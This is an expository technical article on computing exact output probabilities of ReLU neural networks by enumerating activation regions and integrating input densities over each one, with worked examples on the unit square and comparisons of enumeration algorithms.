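# Exact output probabilities of ReLU networks by summing over activation regions

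## What is being computed, and why does it split into a sum over regions?

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose neurons all apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Once training has fixed its weights, the network always gives the same output for the same input. But the input is often uncertain, either because a sensor reading is noisy or because we are interested in a whole population rather than one member of it. If we describe the input with a probability distribution, the output is random too, and we can ask how likely it is to fall in a given range. For ReLU networks, this probability is exactly a finite sum of integrals, one for each region into which the network divides its input space.

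### The network and the question

In a feed-forward network, numbers move through the layers in one direction. Layer ℓ takes the vector $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer before it (with $h_0 = x$, the input), multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and adds a bias vector $v_\ell$:

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + v_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell).$$

Each entry of $z_\ell$ is one neuron's pre-activation, its weighted input before the ReLU. A neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The last layer, L, usually has no ReLU, so the output is $f(x) = z_L$.

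Let the input be a random vector X with density p, so the probability that X falls in a set of inputs is the integral of p over that set. Let S be a target set of outputs defined by linear inequalities, or a union of such sets. The quantity to compute is P(f(X) ∈ S). Linear inequalities cover most of what people want to know about an output, such as whether it stays under a threshold or whether one class scores higher than all the others. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) frames this as a safety question, where S is the set of safe outputs and p models the disturbances that reach the input.

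Fairness audits use the same quantity. Demographic parity compares a hiring network's acceptance rates for disadvantaged and advantaged applicants, and a common requirement is that the first be at least 0.8 times the second. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, rewrite the ratio of these rates in terms of four probabilities: the chance that an applicant is disadvantaged, the chance that an applicant is disadvantaged and accepted, and the same pair for the advantaged group. Group membership is a condition on the input, so it only adds linear inequalities on x.

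Most work on verifying neural networks addresses a different, yes-or-no question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, in which each problem instance consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for proving that every allowed input gives an allowed output, ten points for producing a counterexample, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The frequency of counterexamples doesn't affect the score, so a network that fails in one small part of the input set gets the same verdict as a network that fails on half of it.

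The probability distinguishes these two networks. It also gives the yes-or-no answer in the usual case, where S includes its boundary and p is positive throughout an input box. Because f is continuous, any counterexample then has a small neighbourhood of counterexamples, and that neighbourhood has positive probability. So P(f(X) ∈ S) equals 1 exactly when the property holds for every input in the box.

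### Fixing the activation pattern

The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. For any given input, each ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by either 1 or 0. The list of these multipliers, one per hidden neuron, is the input's activation pattern.

Fix a pattern, and write its zeros and ones for layer ℓ along the diagonal of a matrix $D_\ell$. For every input with that pattern, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) = D_\ell z_\ell$, and the layers collapse one after another. The first pre-activation $z_1 = W_1 x + v_1$ is affine in x, that is, linear plus a constant. If $z_{\ell-1} = M_{\ell-1}x + m_{\ell-1}$, then the next layer has $z_\ell = M_\ell x + m_\ell$ with

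$$M_\ell = W_\ell D_{\ell-1} M_{\ell-1}, \qquad m_\ell = W_\ell D_{\ell-1} m_{\ell-1} + v_\ell.$$

Chaudhari and Moura (2025) use this recursion in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*. At the last layer it gives $f(x) = A_j x + b_j$, where $j$ labels the pattern, $A_j = M_L$ and $b_j = m_L$.

The set of inputs that share pattern j is the activation region $R_j$, or region for short. Each hidden neuron contributes one condition to it. Neuron i of layer ℓ demands $(M_\ell x + m_\ell)_i > 0$ if the pattern has it on, and $(M_\ell x + m_\ell)_i \le 0$ if the pattern has it off. Every one of these conditions is a linear inequality in x, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it a convex polyhedron. Inside a bounded input box it is a polytope. (Anyone coding from Chaudhari and Moura should know that their lemma on this point has a minus sign in front of the constant vector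 where their own recursion calls for a plus.)

The argument is not circular, even though the inequalities for layer 2 assume a pattern in layer 1. The layer 1 inequalities do not depend on any pattern, and any input that satisfies them puts the first layer in the assumed state. The formulas for layer 2 are therefore correct for that input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn.

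*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small network that illustrates the recursion. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The pre-activations of the first layer are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. In one activation pattern, the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off. For this pattern, the conditions from layer 1 are x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0, and the layer outputs the vector (x₁, x₂, 0). With the paper's weights, the pre-activations of layer 2 are then x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0, which adds the conditions x₂ > x₁, x₂ > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. The output layer combines the three results with weights 1, −1 and 1, which gives (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁. The region is therefore the wedge x₂ > x₁ > 0, and the network computes −x₁ on it.

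### The region sum

Every input has exactly one activation pattern. The non-empty regions R₁, …, R_N therefore cover the input space without overlap, and the event f(X) ∈ S splits into N separate events, "X is in $R_j$ and f(X) is in S". Their probabilities add. Within $R_j$ the affine formula can replace f, and the density turns each probability into an integral:

$$P(f(X)\in S)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \int_{\{x\in R_j:\ A_jx+b_j\in S\}} p(x)\,dx.$$

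This region sum is useful because of the shape of its pieces. If S is the set of outputs y with Gy ≤ g, for some matrix G and vector g, then the condition on x within region j is $GA_jx \le g - Gb_j$. This only adds linear inequalities to those that define the region, so the remaining piece is still convex. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) calls this piece the reduced polytope and proves the formula for target sets of the form "every output is at most its threshold", with a density that is piecewise polynomial on a bounded box. If S is a union of overlapping sets, one must first split it into disjoint parts or, when simpler, compute the probability of its complement.

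Many papers use closed polytopes, which include their boundaries, so neighbouring regions share a face and the sum counts it twice. When X has a density, this does not change the result, because each face lies in a hyperplane and so has zero volume, and the integral of a density over a set of zero volume is zero. Kofnov and colleagues therefore require only that the polytopes be "almost disjoint", with overlaps of measure zero. If X has no density, double counting can change the result. For example, if a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, the input may lie exactly on a face with positive probability. The strict rule (on means > 0, off means ≤ 0) is then needed to assign each boundary point to a single region.

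Even with a density, the sum can count a region twice. In the wedge example, the third neuron of layer 2 has a pre-activation of exactly zero throughout the region, because its bias is zero and the only neuron that feeds it is off. If software described "on" by ≥ 0 and "off" by ≤ 0, the entire wedge would satisfy both descriptions and be counted twice. Trained biases are rarely exactly zero, so this problem occurs mostly in hand-built networks, but the strict rule avoids it with no drawback.

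Activation regions are easy to confuse with linear regions, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) complain in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the literature often does so. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is a single affine function, regardless of which neurons are active. Two neighbouring activation regions belong to the same linear region if the network computes the same affine function on both, even though their activation patterns differ. For instance, if every neuron in some layer is off in both regions, the output is constant, so switching a neuron in an earlier layer doesn't affect it. Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions.

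The network of Stargalla and colleagues has seven activation regions. Two are rays, which have no area and so contribute nothing to an integral. The other five form only three linear regions, because the output equals −x₂ on both the lower half-plane and the wedge 0 < x₂ < x₁. Together these two parts span 225 degrees, so their union is not convex and no set of linear inequalities that must all hold at once can describe it. The region sum therefore runs over activation regions, which are always convex. Merging regions would seldom remove many terms anyway. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for generic weights, most activation regions have a different affine function from their neighbours, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are close.

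### An example on the unit square

Let x = (x₁, x₂) be uniform on the unit square, so that p = 1 there and probabilities are areas. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

Suppose we want P(f ≤ 1/2). The first neuron switches on or off along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and the second along the other diagonal, x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines cut the square into four triangles of area 1/4, one for each possible activation pattern.

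| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Triangle | f on it | Part where f ≤ 1/2 | Area of that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left | 0 | all of it | 1/4 |
| on | off | bottom | x₁ − x₂ | all but the corner at (1, 0) | 3/16 |
| off | on | top | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | all but the corner at (1, 1) | 3/16 |
| on | on | right | 2x₁ − 1 | the tip at the centre | 1/16 |

In the left triangle f is zero everywhere, so all of the area counts. In the bottom triangle the condition is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1/2. The line x₁ − x₂ = 1/2 enters at (1/2, 0) and leaves at (3/4, 1/4), and it cuts off a small triangle whose third vertex is (1, 0). That triangle has base 1/2 and height 1/4, hence area 1/16, and 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16 remains. The top triangle is the mirror image: replacing x₂ by 1 − x₂ swaps the two neurons and leaves f unchanged. In the right triangle the condition 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1/2 becomes x₁ ≤ 3/4. This keeps the tip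 at the centre, a copy of the triangle at half the scale, with a quarter of its area, 1/16. The total is

$$P(f\le \tfrac12)=\tfrac14+\tfrac{3}{16}+\tfrac{3}{16}+\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac{11}{16}.$$

An ordinary verifier would report that the property "f ≤ 1/2 on the whole square" is violated and return a point such as (1, 0), where f = 1. If the input were Gaussian, the two switching lines would stay the same and only the four integrals would change.

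Since f = 0 on the whole left triangle, the output has a point mass at 0, meaning that it takes that exact value with positive probability, here 1/4. The output therefore has no ordinary density, because a density integrates to zero over any single point. The cumulative distribution function (cdf), which gives the probability that the output is at most y, is zero for every negative y and jumps to 1/4 at y = 0. So including the boundary of the target set can change the probability, even where the boundaries between regions do not matter. In this example, P(f < 0) is 0 and P(f ≤ 0) is 1/4.

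In any ReLU network with a single output, a point mass appears at $b_j$ whenever $A_j$ is zero on a region of positive probability. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the general case, in which the distribution of a layer's output is a mixture with one component per region. A component whose matrix has too low a rank lies on a flat set of lower dimension, which is a single point when the matrix is zero. Krapf, Hagn and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, report that such degenerate components occur regularly, and they replace the usual notion of density with a piecewise one to accommodate them. In one of their convergence theorems, Kofnov and colleagues have to assume that there are no point masses.

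The output's cdf also jumps in an experiment by Chaudhari and Moura, who trained a network with three hidden layers of four neurons each on a toy data set of two interlocking half-moons and added Gaussian noise to test inputs. A jump means a point mass, and with only four neurons per layer, a likely cause is a region in which a whole layer is off. Chaudhari and Moura attribute the jumps to truncation over disjoint intervals, but this cannot be right. A gap between possible output values would make the cdf flat, and the output has no such gaps, because it is a continuous function of a Gaussian input.

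### Two costs

The region sum is exact and finite, and the work it takes depends on how many regions there are and how hard it is to integrate p over each one. A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns. All four occurred in the square, but in larger networks most patterns match no input, and an algorithm has to find the ones that do. Integrating a uniform density over a triangle needs only school geometry, whereas a network with ten inputs produces ten-dimensional polytopes with potentially one face for every hidden neuron. Over a box, with independent inputs, the integral would factor into one-dimensional integrals. The slanted sides of a general polytope prevent this, and people typically fall back on random sampling, as Chaudhari and Moura point out. The number of regions multiplies the time per integral, so a million regions at one second each take more than eleven days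 when handled one after another.

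## How are the activation regions of a trained network found?

The simplest method goes through all 2ⁿ activation patterns of the n hidden neurons and checks whether any input satisfies each pattern's inequalities. With 64 neurons there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns, so a computer that checked a million per second would need more than half a million years. If the network has few inputs, nearly all of this work is wasted. Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, gives the number of regions for one hidden layer of n neurons with d inputs and generic weights:

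$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

For 64 neurons and two inputs this comes to 2,081.

The saving disappears when the inputs outnumber the neurons, because the sum then equals 2ⁿ. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, treat this as a separate case, and image classifiers easily fall into it. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, cites a count for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden neurons, which took tens of hours and gave on the order of 10⁷ regions. (Since 22 neurons have only 4.2 million patterns, that figure must be rounded up, but it suggests that a large share of the patterns do occur.)

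For networks with few inputs, the practical algorithms construct only the activation patterns that some input produces. They split the input box one neuron at a time, move from each region to its neighbours, or track the vertices and edges of the subdivision. Logic solvers can also list the patterns by treating each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable.

### Splitting one neuron at a time

Suppose a polytope P lies inside a single region of the earlier layers. On P, the next neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so the points where it equals zero lie on a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. This hyperplane splits P in two if the largest and smallest pre-activations on P have opposite signs. We can find each of these values by solving a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard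 software solves these quickly.

```
regions ← [(input box, empty pattern, W_1, v_1)]
for each hidden layer ℓ:
    for each neuron i of layer ℓ:
        new ← []
        for each (P, pattern, M, m) in regions:
            z(x) = row i of (M x + m)
            hi ← maximum of z over P        # linear program
            lo ← minimum of z over P        # linear program
            if hi ≤ 0:
                add (P, pattern + off, M, m) to new
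            else if lo ≥ 0:
                add (P, pattern + on, M, m) to new
            else:
                add (P with z ≤ 0, pattern + off, M, m) to new
                add (P with z ≥ 0, pattern + on, M, m) to new
        regions ← new
    for each (P, pattern, M, m) in regions:
        D ← diagonal matrix of the pattern in layer ℓ
        M ← W_(ℓ+1) D M
        m ← W_(ℓ+1) D m + v_(ℓ+1)
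return regions
```

When the loop ends, M and m are the $A_j$ and $b_j$ of the region sum.

We can trace this on the unit square with the same two neurons as before, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. To show how a second layer works, we give it one neuron with pre-activation f − 1/2, where f is the sum of the first two neurons' ReLU outputs.

| Neuron | Polytope | Smallest value | Largest value | Result |
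|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | square | −1 | 1 | two triangles |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | triangle above the diagonal | −1 | 1 | left and top |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | triangle below the diagonal | −1 | 1 | bottom and right |
| f − 1/2 | left | −1/2 | −1/2 | off, no split |
| f − 1/2 | bottom | −1/2 | 1/2 | split |
| f − 1/2 | top | −1/2 | 1/2 | split |
| f − 1/2 | right | −1/2 | 1/2 | split |

The algorithm finds seven regions out of eight possible patterns, because no input turns on the last neuron while both first-layer neurons are off. The trace uses 14 linear programs, so checking the eight patterns directly would have taken less computation. Splitting only saves computation with more neurons. The four regions where the last neuron is off are the pieces whose areas added up to P(f ≤ 1/2) = 11/16 earlier. The algorithm can therefore treat an inequality in the target set as one extra neuron.

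A short induction proves that the list is complete. The box covers all the inputs, and each split replaces a polytope with two parts that cover it and overlap only on the cut. If an affine function takes both signs on a polytope with positive volume, both parts also have positive volume. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm therefore returns every region with positive volume and no others. In degenerate cases, a hyperplane that only touches P at a corner gives a maximum or minimum of zero and causes no split, and a neuron whose pre-activation is zero throughout P counts as off.

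The list never gets shorter, so N final regions require at most 2nN linear programs. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) uses a recursive version with a single linear program per test, which checks whether the hyperplane and the polytope share a point. This test also succeeds when they only touch, which creates a flat piece with no volume. The paper's pseudocode records 0 for a neuron that does not cut the polytope, whether the neuron is on or off. An implementation for several layers should record which case applies, because the computation for the next layer depends on it.

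Recursion saves memory. A program that follows one branch to the end can integrate the density over the finished region, add the result to the sum and discard the region before starting the next branch, so it stores only the current branch, however many regions there are. Stargalla and colleagues prove a related result, that counting regions needs only polynomial space under three common definitions of a region.

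Balestriero and LeCun compared their exact algorithm with random sampling, which finds regions by drawing inputs and recording their activation patterns. They used single-layer networks with random weights and gave both methods the same computing time. With two inputs and 128 neurons, sampling found all 127 regions. With eight inputs and 128 neurons, it found 35 percent of the 386,566 regions that the exact algorithm found. They report no count for either method with eight inputs and 256 neurons. Sampling mostly misses small regions, which may have little effect on an output probability. The input probabilities of all regions add up to 1, so the total probability of the missing regions is exactly 1 minus the sum for the regions found.

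The branches are independent, so splitting is easy to run in parallel. Drammis and colleagues do this layer by layer and find that the running time grows linearly with the number of regions. They say that their networks are larger than any in the earlier enumeration literature and that parallel computing is essential beyond toy examples. Older versions of the method do more unnecessary work. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, allow for 2ⁿ output polytopes for each polytope that enters a layer of n neurons. Wang keeps a separate list of regions for each neuron and intersects the lists pair by pair, using linear programs to discard empty intersections. Wang's main experiment has seven inputs and ten neurons. Star-set methods do the same splitting but store each piece as the affine image of a polytope.

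### Redundant inequalities

Many of the inequalities that describe a region are redundant, meaning that the region stays the same without them. In the unit square, the right-hand triangle has six inequalities, four from the box and one from each first-layer neuron. Its three sides come from x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so the other three inequalities are redundant.

A linear program can test whether an inequality is redundant. To test x₂ ≥ 0, we drop it and minimise x₂ subject to the other five inequalities. The minimum is 0, at the corner (1, 0), so x₂ can't become negative and the inequality is redundant. To test x₁ ≤ 1, we drop it and maximise x₁. Now x₁ can grow without limit, so the inequality is essential. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, loosen the inequality by one unit instead of dropping it, to reduce errors from limited numerical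 precision. In this example they would allow x₁ ≤ 2, obtain a maximum of 2 and reach the same conclusion.

If two neurons impose the same inequality and we test each against the full list, each makes the other look redundant, so we drop both and the region loses a side. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, therefore remove duplicates before they run any tests. They also use a quick bounding-box test, which they say can identify up to 90 percent of the redundant inequalities without solving a separate linear program for each.

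Gaines and Bi prove that few inequalities are essential in a typical region. Each essential inequality produces a facet, which is a face with one dimension less than the region, such as a side of a polygon. For almost all weights, the average number of facets per region is at most 2d, regardless of the network's width and depth. The largest networks they fully enumerated had five inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and the regions had 9.8 facets on average.

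Removing the redundant inequalities greatly reduces the work of integration. Many integration methods start from the vertices of the polytope. In d dimensions, at least d inequalities hold with equality at each vertex, so a naive search tries every choice of d inequalities. With five inputs and 64 inequalities there are 7.6 million choices, but with only the ten essential inequalities there are 252. Sampling methods also have fewer inequalities to check at each point.

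### Walking from region to region

Vincent and Schwager start from a single input. They run it through the network to get its activation pattern, write down the region's inequalities and remove the redundant ones. Each remaining inequality defines a facet shared with a neighbouring region. They compute the neighbour's pattern, add it to a queue if it is new, and repeat these steps for each queued pattern until the queue is empty.

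The difficult step is finding the neighbour's pattern, because several neurons sometimes switch at the same facet. In the small network of Stargalla and colleagues, for example, four of the six hidden neurons switch at the positive x₁-axis. Below the axis, where x₂ < 0, the first-layer neuron −x₂ is on and the neuron x₂ is off. Above it, their states are reversed. Two neurons in the second layer copy these two, so they switch as well. Flipping just one of the four would give a pattern that no input produces.

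Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that covers such cases. Pre-activations are continuous, so a neuron whose pre-activation is nonzero in the interior of the shared facet has the same state on both sides. Only neurons whose pre-activation is zero on the whole facet can switch. These are the neurons whose inequality coincides with that of the facet, or whose pre-activation is zero throughout the current region. The algorithm sets their states layer by layer, recomputing each neuron's pre-activation for the new region.

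The walk reaches every region with positive volume if the input set is convex. A convex set contains the straight segment between a point inside the starting region and a point inside any other region. If the segment passes through a corner or another face of lower dimension than a facet, a tiny shift of one endpoint avoids it. The segment then crosses only facets, so the walk can follow it from region to region.

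To avoid visiting a region twice, the algorithm stores the activation pattern of each region it finds, using one bit per neuron. It can save each region's polytope and affine function to disk or, to compute probabilities, integrate over the polytope immediately. Each region requires at most one linear program per neuron, plus the computation of its neighbours' patterns. If the walk stops early, the sum of the terms so far is a lower bound on the probability, because every term is nonnegative.

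Gaines and Bi use a similar walk but assume generic weights, so that exactly one neuron switches at each facet. This assumption fails only for a set of weights of measure zero, but the network in the example above is in that set. Their largest complete searches, for trained networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, found 5.03 million regions on average. Complete enumeration was intractable for two networks with 128 hidden neurons each, and Gaines and Bi stopped those searches at 8 million regions. One network had eight inputs and was trained on California house prices. The other consisted of the last layers of an image classifier and took a ten-dimensional input.

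One of their results also shows how hard it is to find every region in floating-point arithmetic. With a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and five inputs, every generic network has exactly 6,885 regions. Their reported average is 6,884.87, so at least one run found too few, most likely because of rounding. The missing probability is probably tiny, and subtracting the sum of the found regions' input probabilities from 1 would give its size.

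### Tracking vertices and edges

Splitting and walking treat each region separately, although neighbouring regions share vertices and edges. Away from the boundary of the input set, an edge in d dimensions belongs to 2^(d−1) regions, so when a new neuron cuts that edge, both methods process the same intersection 2^(d−1) times. Berzins avoids this repetition by storing only vertices and edges, each with a list of signs showing whether each neuron is positive, negative or zero there.

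The algorithm starts with the corners and edges of the input box and adds one neuron at a time:

1. Run the network at every vertex.
2. Record the sign of the new neuron's pre-activation there.
3. Find the edges whose endpoints have opposite signs.
4. Place a new vertex on each of these edges, at the point where linear interpolation gives zero, and split the edge there.
5. Connect the new vertices in pairs. Each two-dimensional face that the neuron cuts has exactly two split edges, and a new edge joins their new vertices.

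Step 4 is exact because the pre-activation is affine along every existing edge. The method needs no linear programs, and its steps are simple array operations that suit a graphics processor.

On the unit square, the first neuron's pre-activation is zero along the line x₁ = x₂, which passes through the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). None of the four sides has endpoints with opposite signs, so step 3 splits no edges and the algorithm misses the diagonal. Berzins excludes this case by assuming that no existing vertex lies on a new zero set. If we change the first pre-activation to x₁ − x₂ + 1/10, its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) become 1/10, 11/10, 1/10 and −9/10. The left and top sides now have endpoints with opposite signs. Interpolation places new vertices at (0, 1/10) and (9/10, 1), and the edge between them is the correct cut. Almost all weights satisfy the assumption. When it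 fails, a small random shift of the box or the biases usually restores it, although shifting the biases changes the network slightly.

In theory, the running time is proportional to the number of vertices, but Berzins's implementation scales slightly worse because it sorts the faces to pair them up. He tested it on a consumer graphics card, using random networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and between one and ten inputs. The implementation handled millions of vertices and edges in seconds, and memory was the main limit. He considers the method impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. The vertex positions were accurate to about one ten-millionth of the box's width.

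To sum over the regions, we also need to know which vertices belong to which region. The sign lists contain this information, but Berzins warns that recovering the regions takes considerable extra time and memory. An advantage is that the vertices are then already available for the integration. Kofnov and colleagues use Berzins's algorithm to find the regions in an example with two inputs and 12 neurons, then cut each polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles.

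SplineCam, by Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), computes the regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Within each polygon of the slice, the next layer's zero sets are straight lines. SplineCam computes where they cross, sorts the crossings along each line and connects them into a graph. It then finds the new polygons by searching for the shortest cycles in this graph, and repeats this for the next layer. Because the polygons are always two-dimensional, SplineCam can handle very large networks. But a plane has zero volume in a space with three or more dimensions, so the slice only gives a probability if the random input stays on it, for example if the noise has only two independent directions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as a topic for future research.

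### Measured speeds

Vincent and Schwager give both region counts and times, as do Humayun and colleagues. The oscillator model in the table is a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, applied ten times in a row. The taxiing system combines a network that predicts camera images, a steering network, and a model of the aircraft's motion. VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

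| Algorithm | Network | Input set | Regions | Time | Regions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral marching | oscillator model | 2 inputs | 33,946 | 16 minutes | 35 |
| Polyhedral marching | taxiing system | 2 inputs | 93,298 | 44 hours | 0.6 |
| SplineCam | one layer of 1,000 neurons | plane in 8,002 dimensions | 132,000 | 134 seconds | about 1,000 |
| SplineCam | VGG16 | plane | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes | about 2 |

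Both algorithms slow down sharply on more complex networks. The taxiing system took about 60 times as long per region as the oscillator model, even though it ran on a desktop with two server processors and the oscillator model ran on a 2013 laptop. At 35 regions per second, finding five million regions would take a single machine about 40 hours, not counting integration.

Comparisons on the same problem are rarer. Berzins's method was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam on networks with two inputs, partly because SplineCam does its graph search on the CPU. Vincent and Schwager compared their walk with a layer-by-layer method on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. For two networks that violated a safety property, the walk found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds, while the layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. For two networks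 that satisfied the property, the walk had to cover every region and took 20 and 32 seconds, while the layer-by-layer method took 9 and 17. An exact probability also requires every region, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and in it the layer-by-layer method was about twice as fast.

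## How is the input density integrated over one region?

Once an algorithm has found a region, it must still integrate the density p over the part that the network maps into the target set. Uniform and polynomial densities have exact formulas, while a Gaussian density usually requires numerical integration. In all three cases, the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs d.

### Uniform inputs

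If the input is uniform on a box, the probability of a piece is its volume divided by the volume of the box. The volume of a simplex with vertices s₀, …, s_d is a determinant:

$$\mathrm{vol}=\frac{1}{d!}\,\bigl|\det(s_1-s_0,\ \dots,\ s_d-s_0)\bigr|.$$

For any other polytope, we can find the vertices, cut the polytope into simplices and add up their volumes. Cutting it this way is called triangulation, even in higher dimensions. In the example on the unit square, the part of the bottom triangle where f ≤ 1/2 is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). The diagonal from (0, 0) to (3/4, 1/4) splits it into two triangles with determinants 1/8 and 1/4. Their areas are 1/16 and 1/8, which add up to the 3/16 found earlier.

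The number of simplices can be very large even when the polytope has few facets. A box in d dimensions has only 2d facets, the same as Gaines and Bi's upper limit for the average region, but it has 2^d corners. Each corner must belong to at least one simplex, and a simplex has only d + 1 corners, so a box with 20 inputs needs at least about 50,000 simplices. The simplest way to triangulate a cube makes one simplex for each ordering of the coordinates, which gives 3.6 million simplices for ten inputs. Searching for a smaller triangulation is seldom worthwhile. Baldoni, Berline and colleagues (2008) point out in *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* that finding the smallest one is NP-hard even in three dimensions.

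Lawrence (1989), in *Polytope Volume Computation*, avoids triangulation by adding one number per vertex. His formula applies when exactly d of the inequalities $a_i\cdot x\le b_i$ hold with equality at each vertex. We choose a vector c such that c·x is not constant along any edge. At each vertex v, we write c as a combination $\gamma_1a_{i_1}+\dots+\gamma_da_{i_d}$ of the d vectors whose inequalities are tight there. Then

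$$\mathrm{vol}=\sum_{v}\frac{(c\cdot v)^d}{d!\;|\det(a_{i_1},\dots,a_{i_d})|\;\gamma_1\cdots\gamma_d}.$$

For the same quadrilateral and c = (2, 1), the terms are:

| Vertex | c·v | Determinant | γ₁γ₂ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| (1/2, 0) | 1 | 1 | −6 | −1/12 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 7/4 | 2 | 3/4 | 49/48 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 3/2 | 2 | −3/4 | −3/4 |

The sum is 9/48 = 3/16, as it should be. The largest term is more than five times the area, and most of it cancels. Lawrence warns that in higher dimensions the terms can be so much larger than the volume that rounding errors destroy the result. Exact fractions avoid the rounding errors but can become very long. The amount of computation also grows with the number of vertices. By the bound Lawrence quotes, a polytope with ten dimensions and 20 facets can have up to 4,004 vertices, and one with 20 dimensions and 40 facets can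 have up to about 40 million.

### Polynomial densities

Many bounded inputs have a polynomial or piecewise polynomial density. For example, the Beta(2, 2) distribution has density 6x(1 − x) between 0 and 1. To integrate such a density over a polytope, we again cut the polytope into simplices and use a formula for each one.

The formula is simplest on the standard simplex Δ, where all coordinates are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. For a monomial of total degree t,

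$$\int_\Delta x_1^{\alpha_1}\cdots x_d^{\alpha_d}\,dx=\frac{\alpha_1!\cdots\alpha_d!}{(d+t)!}.$$

Lasserre (2019), in *Simple Formula for Integration of Polynomials on a Simplex*, gives a short proof. Let h(y) be the integral of the monomial over Δ scaled by a factor y. Rescaling the coordinates shows that h(y) = y^(d+t) h(1), so the integral of h(y)e^(−y) over all y ≥ 0 is (d + t)! h(1). Swapping the order of integration turns this into the integral of the monomial times e^(−x₁−…−x_d) over all nonnegative x, which is a product of d one-dimensional integrals with values α₁!, …, α_d!. Dividing by (d + t)! gives the formula.

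Lasserre then rearranges the result so that each degree needs only one evaluation. Multiply every coefficient of the polynomial f by the factorials of its exponents to get a new polynomial $\hat f$, and let $\hat f_j$ be the part of $\hat f$ with degree j. If f has degree t, then

$$\int_\Delta f\,dx=\frac1{d!}\Bigl(\hat f_0+\sum_{j=1}^{t}\hat f_j(\xi_j)\Bigr),$$

where every coordinate of the point $\xi_j$ equals $((d+1)(d+2)\cdots(d+j))^{-1/j}$. Lasserre's own example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂² in two dimensions. The coordinates are 1/3 for degree one and 1/√12 for degree two, and the integral is ½(1/3 + 1/12 + 2/12) = 7/24.

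For any other simplex, we substitute x = s₀ + By, where the columns of B are the edges from s₀ to the other vertices, and multiply the result by |det B|. (Lasserre's version omits the absolute value, which a program needs if the vertices come in the wrong order.) Suppose that in the square example x₁ follows the Beta(2, 2) distribution and x₂ is uniform. The right triangle's share of f ≤ 1/2 has corners (1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4) and (3/4, 3/4), so |det B| = 1/8 and x₁ = 1/2 + (y₁ + y₂)/4. The density 6x₁(1 − x₁) becomes

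$$\tfrac32-\tfrac38\,(y_1^2+2y_1y_2+y_2^2).$$

The factorials double the coefficients of the two squares and leave the mixed term unchanged. At ξ₂, each product of two coordinates is 1/12, so the formula gives ½(3/2 − 3/8 · 6/12) = 21/32. Multiplying by 1/8 gives a probability of 21/256, or 0.082. This is higher than the 0.0625 for two uniform inputs because the Beta distribution puts more weight on values of x₁ near 1/2, where the triangle has its tip.

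Kofnov and colleagues apply Lasserre's formula to every simplex in every piece, which lets them compute an exact cdf for Beta-distributed inputs. If the density is piecewise polynomial, they first intersect each region with each part of the input box where a single polynomial applies. A density with ten parts can therefore produce up to ten times as many polytopes.

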